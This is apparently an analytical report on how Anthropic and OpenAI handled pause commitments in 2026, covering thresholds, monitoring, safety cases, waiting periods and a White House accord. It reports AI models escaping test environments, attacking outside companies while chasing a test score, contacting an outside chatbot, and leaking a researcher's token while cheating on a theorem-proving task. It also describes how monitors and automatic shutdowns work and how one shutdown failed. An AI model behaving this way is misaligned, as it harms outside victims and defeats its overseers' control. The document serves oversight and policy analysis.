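In its second regular risk report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also disclosed an internal system called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was noticeably better than Anthropic's best released model at many internal tasks, and staff used it heavily, but the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements between models.

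The company wrote that its leading indicators pointed to AI research accelerating "by less than a factor of 2", with the threshold at roughly two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined something nearer to 1.5. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

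Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. In 2023, following the safeguards would have meant meeting a standard the company had set beforehand. By August 2026 no such standard remained for models beyond ASL-3, so Anthropic was both choosing the safeguards and judging whether they were enough. It may have been right about the risk, since METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models' automated research was low. Four days after Anthropic published the report, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work.

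The report persuaded Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the new system, that risk reports were useful. He wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

### Is the promise easier or harder to check?

The table applies the seven-part test to the promise in three versions of the policy.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
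|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models outrun the safeguards for their level | A model nears a threshold without the required safeguards | AI research threshold, plus a clear lead or demonstrably safe rivals |
| Measurement | Specified tests every three months, with a sixfold margin | Overall case, at least every six months | Evidence and argument, with no fixed tests |
| Judge | The company | The company | The company, with outside comment in some cases |
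| Side conditions | None, except in an extreme emergency | May relax safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Both required delays depend on rivals |
| Action | Pause training or delay release | Do not train or deploy | Delay development and release |
| Resumption | Safeguards for the level are in place | Required safeguards are in place | Strong safety argument, loss of lead, or parity with safe rivals |
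| Rule for changes | Company may revise | Company may revise | Board approves, and the company publishes the text by the day it takes effect |

Anthropic's promise to pause became harder to check in October 2024, when the company replaced fixed tests with an overall judgment, and again in February 2026, when it made the remaining delays depend on its competitors. An outsider could once have found that the company ran a test three days late, but would now need to know how far ahead Anthropic is, or how safe each of its rivals is, to judge whether it should have paused.

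Anthropic's other conduct has become easier to check. Outsiders can see whether it published a report on time, whether it met a dated goal, and what METR thought of its reasoning. Although they know much more about the risks than in 2023, they have fewer ways to show that Anthropic has broken a promise by continuing to develop AI.

The difference mattered in practice within nine months. In its filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the AI research threshold, the successor to AI R&D-5. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to put the required safeguards in place, stop, or publicly invoke its exception. Under version 3.4, it had a list of planned safety measures to carry out and was still "evaluating the implications". Later that month it paused the general release of new advanced models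 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but it did so voluntarily.

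## OpenAI's "Critical" threshold and its pauses in 2026

OpenAI retained its written promise to halt development after Anthropic withdrew its own, and in August 2026 it had to decide how the promise applied to a model it was building. This is the only time so far that a leading AI company has had to decide how a written threshold for halting development applied. OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times between July and September, sometimes because of the threshold and otherwise because its models had got out of their test environments.

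### What Critical means for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the Preparedness Framework's definition of the Critical level for cybersecurity, which a model can reach in either of two ways. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and if these include exploits "of all severity levels". (A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) It also qualifies if, told only the broad aim, it can plan "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" and carry them out from start to finish.

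Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" that are good enough for a Critical model. The same promise covers biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement, but so far only the cybersecurity threshold has affected OpenAI's work.

The definition is concrete by the standards of this field, but it gives no number for "many" and no test for "novel", and both omissions mattered within months.

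### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first argument, in February 2026, concerned the lower level, High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach High for cybersecurity, and safety experts claimed that the company had left out safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. These safeguards should catch a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities while they use it heavily for research. Nolan (2026) recounts the dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*.

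OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

OpenAI's interpretation may have been correct. But it added a second capability to the trigger, and "extended" could mean an afternoon or a month. It also put the burden of proof on those who thought the model dangerous, because OpenAI could omit the safeguards until somebody showed that the model had long-range autonomy. By July these models were reportedly operating on their own for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, had raised the complaint in February and now asked where the safeguards were.

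### Had the July models already reached Critical?

The July attack on Hugging Face and other companies began in a locked test environment, and two OpenAI models took part in it. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High. The other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, several experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the unreleased model "looks awfully like" one that met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnson said that "a plain reading" of the threshold suggested the models had reached it, partly because they had worked independently over a weekend. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

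Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the July attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. On that reading, a model could break into several companies without meeting the definition. The word "many" creates the same difficulty, since a single incident can involve only a limited number of systems.

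The experts' case is stronger under the second half of the definition, which contains neither phrase. Nobody had told the models to attack a company. They were trying to do well on a test, which is less guidance than the "high level desired goal" that the definition allows. OpenAI could still have argued that the targets weren't hardened or that the strategy wasn't novel, but it did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with external advisers, which the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee.

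OpenAI later said it had immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research computing clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely restart. OpenAI paused this work in response to the incident and did not present the pause as an application of the Critical rule.

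### August: "we cannot rule out"

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It based this conclusion on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, and announced it the next day. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI added that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. It did not name the unreleased model from July, so it still had not directly answered Calvin's question about that model.

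OpenAI had reversed the burden of proof since February, when it did not apply an extra safeguard to GPT-5.3-Codex because the model had not demonstrated a capability. It placed new restrictions on Astra because it could not show that the model lacked one. This approach is much safer, and it resembles Anthropic's decision to activate its third safety level when its biology tests were inconclusive. OpenAI had also set a precedent in June 2025, when it announced extra safeguards for biology as its models approached the High threshold.

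OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights. Other activities could continue. OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

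The framework uses the word "halt", which is stronger than "slow". OpenAI can fairly reply that the halt applies when a model reaches Critical, and that on 7 August it knew only that Astra might have reached it. That reply no longer worked after 1 September, when OpenAI placed a model at Critical outright. But by then it had defined stricter security requirements for its research. If those were the "specified" standards that the promise requires, the condition for ending the halt was met before the halt was due to begin.

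That outcome points to faulty wording more than to bad faith. Letting only the compliant work go ahead is a reasonable way for OpenAI to meet its separate requirement for safeguards during development if the security requirements are strict enough, which OpenAI also judged for itself.

### The two-week pause

On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account of what it had stopped. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and this pause seems to have ended before OpenAI announced it. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of Astra workloads that did not yet meet the new requirements.

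OpenAI continued much of its other work, including smaller training runs and evaluations, which it used to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Some of Astra's own training and testing already met the new requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. It reported no pause in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so TIME's description was broader than the company's. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, summarised the news by saying that OpenAI had "paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety".

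OpenAI gave two causes for the August pause, the July incident and the Astra finding, and said that rapid progress in its research had added urgency. Nobody outside the company can tell whether either cause would have been enough alone.

The conditions for restarting were more specific for individual workloads than for the largest run. Each workload had to run in a stronger sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. OpenAI also wanted its networks arranged so that one successful break-in would not be enough to give a model internet access. It required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it monitored any use of Astra with tools.

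The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a problem. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

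OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The company also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses in which models had tools. That admission gives some support to critics who had said since February that the internal safeguards were inadequate, but it doesn't settle what the framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex.

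OpenAI gave no comparable list for the largest run. It wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but didn't say how much evidence or who would assess it.

### The September pause

The new monitoring only partly worked the next time a model escaped. On 20 September, an internal research model in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody ended the run by hand for another two and a half hours.

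If this was a highest-priority alert, OpenAI's August rule gave the teams 30 minutes to show that it was false or pause the run. The run continued for about two hours past that limit. OpenAI had detected the problem quickly but failed to turn the run off, which should have been easier.

The resulting pause was the broadest of the year. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. The pause did not cover work with less capable models or running the most capable ones without tools. By the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI announced the pause several days after it began and hours after disclosing further incidents, including one in which a model published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task.

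OpenAI began this pause because one of the safeguards specified for a Critical model had visibly failed in an incident, not because of a new finding about capability. Under a strict reading of the Preparedness Framework, it may not have had to stop, because those safeguards had already been specified.

OpenAI said that work would resume after it had validated its fixes and completed further adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. TechSpot's account of these conditions includes no pass mark. OpenAI would not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment instead. It thereby sacrificed a training run that it could have repaired and continued.

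On 23 October, about three weeks after the date it later gave for the end of the pause, OpenAI announced that it had resumed frontier training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models had restarted, with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company disclosed a flaw in a widely used piece of software at the same time.

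### Safety cases as a condition for continuing

On 28 September, three days before the pause ended, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a training run is safe enough to start or continue. These guidelines are the closest the company has come to a written condition for resuming after a pause.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of the guidelines by 卜, describes the procedure. The team behind a training run writes a safety case explaining how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone else then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and the head or a vice president of research, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

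Under the Critical rule, OpenAI halts after its leadership accepts that a model has reached a threshold, so one doubtful executive can't stop anything alone. Under the guidelines, one executive's veto is enough, even without agreement on what the model can do. However, the reviewers are all OpenAI employees, and the veto is only useful if one of them is willing to use it against their colleagues' wishes. To address this, the guidelines make safety part of the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run. They also give the board's Safety and Security Committee access to the safety case, and auditors enough access to verify it.

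Two provisions cover stopping a run that has already begun. OpenAI should have a plan to pause every run that relies on a safety case if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines that case. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a set deadline.

That second rule would not have stopped the run on 20 September. A person acknowledged the alert within three minutes, well inside any plausible deadline, but the run continued. A rule that addressed this failure would stop the run first and let people restart it after checking the alert.

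OpenAI moved closer to this in November. On the 9th it introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and on the 18th it described its safety measures for research, use by its own staff, and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a research job stopped, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI also requires a review each time a model moves to the next stage, and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

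The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so they don't include the time people take to decide. The automatic stop matters more because it removes that decision in the most obvious case. It works only if the monitors detect a problem and the shutdown succeeds. In September, the monitors detected the problem but the shutdown failed.

OpenAI said it was still putting the September guidelines into practice and that they were likely to change. They are therefore a better guide to how it intends to approve future runs than to how it approved the restart on 1 October.

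### The pauses compared

| Pause | Set off by | Stopped | Continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, after Hugging Face | Incident | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Runs without code or internet tools | Case-by-case approval under new controls |
| Astra, from 7 August | Capability finding | Astra activities below the new security requirements | Astra activities that met them | Meeting the requirements |
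| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Incident and capability finding | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller runs and evaluations | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Largest run, on hold on 18 August | Incident and capability finding | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Smaller runs and evaluations | More evidence of alignment |
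| 20 September to 1 October | Incident | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Less capable models, and use without tools | Validated fixes and adversarial testing |

OpenAI made all of these decisions itself, and it didn't say in either of its August statements who had decided what. Outsiders couldn't tell, for example, whether its Safety Advisory Group had recommended a full halt and its leadership had chosen something less.

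Only the narrow pause on 7 August was caused by the written threshold alone. An incident is in some ways a better trigger, because outsiders don't need to interpret test scores to know that a disclosed incident has happened. But a company that waits for incidents acts only after its safeguards have failed, as in July, when other companies had already been attacked.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

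Altman said in August that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety, and there is a good case that it did. It announced the Astra finding the day after reaching it, while it was still uncertain, and restricted the model before any outsider could have known there was a reason to. It accepted delays and a large computing bill without asking its rivals to do the same. Four days before OpenAI's 18 August announcement, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its own most capable models. In September, OpenAI stopped more than its framework clearly required.

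But a promise to "act" is much easier to keep than a promise to "halt further development", because extra monitoring or a new encryption policy counts as acting. If OpenAI promised to do something substantial when models became dangerous, it kept that promise. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the promise it had written down, and the answer depends on three complaints.

The complaint about lateness is the hardest to answer. Experts were pointing to the Critical threshold by 25 July, and on 7 August OpenAI first acknowledged that a model might have reached it. Thirteen days is not long for a difficult technical judgment, but the acknowledgement concerned a different model. OpenAI never explained in its August statements why the more capable of the July models had not met the second half of the definition. If a company has an incident of this kind and its written threshold seems to describe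 it, the company should give the public that explanation, even if it concludes that the threshold was not met.

Critics can also point out that the halt was partial. How much that matters depends on its purpose. If it was meant to prevent another escape, continuing the work that met higher security standards made sense, though those standards proved inadequate in September. If it was meant to give people more time before models became more capable, the pauses achieved little. The two with definite lengths total 25 days. By the latest estimate, METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, so even a complete stop for 25 days would leave models with horizons about 15 percent shorter than otherwise. The hold on the largest run may have delayed OpenAI by more than that, but the company gave no figure.

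The remaining complaint is that OpenAI was rewriting the rules while they applied. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the August account as an admission that the "safety rulebook is outdated". OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. The changes it described in August and September mostly added requirements, and they covered training, for which the old rules had few requirements. Anthropic's rewrite in February, by contrast, removed a promise to stop. But OpenAI has not said whether the new framework will keep its own promise to halt, and it could drop that promise in the same document that tightens its monitoring.

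### A revision still to come

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early November. Its *Safety* newsroom listed none between 7 October and 9 November, although it did list new safety reports, an updated specification of how models should behave, and the announcement of Control Room. The Frontier Governance Framework from May is not the promised revision. It came out before OpenAI promised one, and when OpenAI announced it, the company called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

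The update OpenAI had expected to make before any model reached Critical was therefore still missing in early November, when the company already listed GPT-6 Astra among its latest products.

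## From endorsing a slower pace to measurable limits

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down now, where he had previously referred to a future level of capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he still rejected a halt but wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He had changed his mind because of the July attack by OpenAI's agents and the faster progress since the summer. A leader who wants to slow down now doesn't need a trigger, but still has to say how much slower companies should go and who will check.

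### The three-step plan

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access. They verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes this difficult.
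3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators can make a company's promise to slow down believable, but they don't slow it down themselves. The limits on progress would slow development, but they depend on an agreement with rivals, the same condition Amodei had raised at Davos in January.

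Amodei attached no rate or capability level to any of the three steps. The word "unchecked" also allows progress at full speed if somebody is checking it. He defines pacing as companies taking "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming it. A company whose safeguards always kept up with its models could meet that definition without slowing at all. The same is true of an if-then commitment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) credits Amodei with some figures only in the sequel, which came out in November.

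### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei the same day that the industry should slow down together, according to the lawsuit that subscribers later brought against their companies. That is a real change from "at some point", but it doesn't mean they accepted embedded evaluators, and it doesn't specify how fast any of their companies may go.

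Altman gave the most practical reply, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. He was giving up two common reasons for delay. He did not say how much slower OpenAI would go or whether it would keep to the slower pace if its rivals didn't follow. OpenAI did pause some training later that month, but because a model had escaped.

Hassabis had said in July that the leading labs could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. When he agreed in September that companies should slow down, he seemed to accept that such risks had come to light. His main objection to the 2023 pause letter had been that one large developer might refuse to take part, and his endorsement did not settle what Google would do in that case.

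Musk's agreement was the most surprising, because his company had been absent from the employees' letter in July. It was also the hardest to rely on, because he signed the 2023 pause letter but his company went on to train frontier models.

### The November sequel

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, put forward five principles for legislation on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which had been working on proposals for pacing for several months, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's proposals at length:

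- Companies must assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and must publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test frontier models.
- Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
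- The government must be able to pace the frontier as a whole.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. In June, he had asked only for the power to block a release. The difference is important because OpenAI had not released one of the models behind the July attack.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would not let a company escape liability for harm merely by complying with the federal rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. He is less impressed by Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which he takes to mean that companies can reach acceptable risk through operational excellence and moderate caution.

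### The waiting period

The speed limit is the most measurable part of the proposal. As Amodei points out, AI companies have used models for years to do minor jobs such as writing code that filters data, so a ban on all self-improvement would make little sense. To distinguish those jobs from a model building its own successor, he proposes a waiting period, a fixed time during which a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his comparison with "a control rod", which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

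A waiting period avoids much of the trouble with capability thresholds because nobody has to decide whether a model is superhuman or whether AI progress has doubled. The period begins when a company finishes training a model, and an evaluator inside the company can find out when that was.

Anthropic promised to try a shorter version itself. As Häggström quotes the promise, the company will not use a model for research on improving future models' capabilities "for the first 14 days after training". The promise covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", which could mean an advance on Anthropic's own best model or on the best model anyone has built. Under the second meaning, Anthropic would not have to wait if its new model only caught up with a rival's.

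The phrase "after training" leaves another gap. Training a frontier model takes a long time, and a partly trained version may already be better than the company's previous model. Read literally, the promise would let researchers use that version until training ended and the 14 days began. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, but a binding rule would have to cover unfinished models too.

### The six-week delay and the trigger that remains

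Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the delay moves the start of training from November to January.

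This slowdown has a stated length, six weeks, and Anthropic undertook it without asking rivals to match it. An outsider still can't check that length without knowing when the company had originally planned to start training. Embedded evaluators could confirm the original date, since they would see the schedule before the company announced a change to it. They could also report whether the security work was finished when training began, which matters more than whether six weeks had passed.

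Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence against the fear that any company that slows alone will lose its investors, since it covers only one morning's trading and the promised delays were short.

The sequel still contains one of the old vague triggers. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". No AI leader has promised a stronger action. But the trigger is a change in Anthropic's beliefs, and the company did not say what evidence would change them. The promise is also hard to reconcile with calling a stop "infeasible". Amodei may mean that stopping the whole world is infeasible but one company can always stop, in which case critics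 such as Steven Sinofsky have been right about the second point.

The table applies the seven-part test to the limit on progress from September and the two promises from November.

| | Limits on the rate of progress | Anthropic's 14-day wait | "We would stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None needed, since it should begin now | A new model "advances the frontier of capabilities" | Anthropic no longer believes AI can be built safely |
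| Measurement | No | No test named | No |
| Judge | Not settled | Anthropic, with evaluators able to check | Anthropic |
| Side conditions | Agreement among companies, and government support | None stated | None stated |
| Action | Slower progress, with no rate | No use of the model to improve later models' capabilities | Stop |
| Resumption | No | 14 days have passed | No |
| Rule for changes | No | None stated, but Amodei calls it an experiment | No |

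The 14-day wait is the only one of the three that Anthropic could clearly be caught breaking, and it also burdens the company least.

### How much time a waiting period gains

A company that has to wait before using its newest model continues its research with the previous one, so it loses only the extra work the new model would have done.

Suppose each new model takes 240 units of research to produce. A company can do 2 units a day with its current model, and each new model doubles the previous rate. The table shows when the company would finish its next four models.

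| | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Model 3 | Day 180 | Day 187 | Day 210 |
| Model 4 | Day 210 | Day 224 | Day 270 |
| Model 5 | Day 225 | Day 246 | Day 300 |

The old model does half as much in 14 days as the new one would, so the company loses seven days with each wait. If a new model makes research r times as fast, a wait of w days loses the company w(1 − 1/r) days, as long as the wait ends before the company finishes the next model. The loss is small when each model is only slightly better than the last. If a new model made research 10 percent faster, a 14-day wait would lose the company a little more than one day, though a company that made many small improvements would lose that time with each one.

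The AI Futures Project has a much more detailed model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland reports its estimates for two milestones. The earlier one is an AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research. The later one is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
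|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that the range of outcomes for the longer waiting period is wide. The estimates for 60 to 90 days also assume, generously, that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, the delay would be shorter. The 14-day figures assume that the practice continues throughout the period when AI is accelerating research, which Anthropic has not promised. If Anthropic waited alone, a rival might reach both milestones first.

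Gould and Bostock ran the project's latest model separately for a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The two sets of results are broadly consistent, since lost time adds up as development goes on. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The waiting period is only one of his five principles, so the rest of the delay would have to come from the other four.

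Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. He notes that the company is continuing its research. If its researchers find better methods during those six weeks, the run will start late but produce a better model than it would have in November.

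Lotz reports that Amodei wrote that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. By slowing down for six weeks, Anthropic could lose much of a lead over OpenAI or Google, which would be a real sacrifice, yet hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous system.

Häggström judges the 14-day promise by how much time it gives everyone, and finds it extremely feeble. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In September he thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but he now puts the figure at 85. Häggström himself wants the car to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take another six generations of Claude to reach its most dangerous stage. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but the actual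 delay would be shorter because research would continue during each wait.

Lifland is more favourable, calling the 14-day trial "non-negligible" and seeing some value in practising the technique before anyone needs a longer version. That seems right, because a company that has tried the rule will know which uses of a model count as capabilities research and how people get around the wait, and legislators will need to know both.

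### Caps on computing or thresholds for models

The AI Futures Project likes waiting periods but would rather slow AI by capping the computing power that companies can use for research and development. Amodei thinks it is more promising to block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds without "corresponding improvements in safety and security".

The project's preference rests partly on doubt that anyone can judge those improvements well enough. If a model reaches a threshold, somebody has to decide whether its safeguards are adequate, and Lifland thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so immature. The disputes over OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's threshold for AI research support his view. A cap requires inspectors to establish how much computing a company used and for what purpose. The purpose can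 be difficult to establish, because a company can relabel its work as safety research, but that is still easier than deciding whether a new model is safe.

The two sides also disagree about how long a slowdown has to last. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. His group would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, the group would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. For someone with that view, a threshold has a serious drawback, because a company can return to full speed as soon as its safeguards satisfy the judge, whereas a cap slows research from the first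 day until somebody lifts it. Another of the group's posts is titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

Amodei's approach makes more sense than a cap if careful developers can make the risk very small, as he believes. It would let a company that invested heavily in security and alignment continue, while a careless one would have to wait. A cap would hold back both equally and give neither much reason to improve its safeguards. Like the computing thresholds in existing laws, a fixed cap would also weaken as methods became more efficient, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

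He acknowledges that a power to block models invites abuse, and wants a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The government forced Anthropic to withdraw its own models in June, which explains the concern. Lifland supports giving the government this power despite its many problems, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. The two policies are compatible, since regulators could cap research computing to set the general pace and still block a particular model they thought too dangerous.

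### What the companies have done since September

Anthropic has done the most to carry out Amodei's plan. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Limits on what the evaluators can tell the public remain a problem, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

The auditors in OpenAI's September guidelines would have narrower access, and an auditor checking one safety case may never hear the staff's concerns. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the July attack. An evaluator who worked alongside those employees could have heard the concerns and reported them.

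The broadest agreement since Amodei's essay is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed on 29 September. According to Duball, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their safety staff enough authority to prevent unauthorised hacking, bring in independent assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

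None of the four points limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies signed during OpenAI's September pause, so OpenAI was already slowing down for safety reasons when it joined an agreement that didn't call for a slowdown.

The accord has since become easier to check. The White House task force that oversees it formally adopted a charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

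| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

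On 1 January, outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced its plan, and probably whether it has an auditor. The later items are weaker, because each company sets its own minimum standards and need only "aim" to hold the meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments also remain voluntary.

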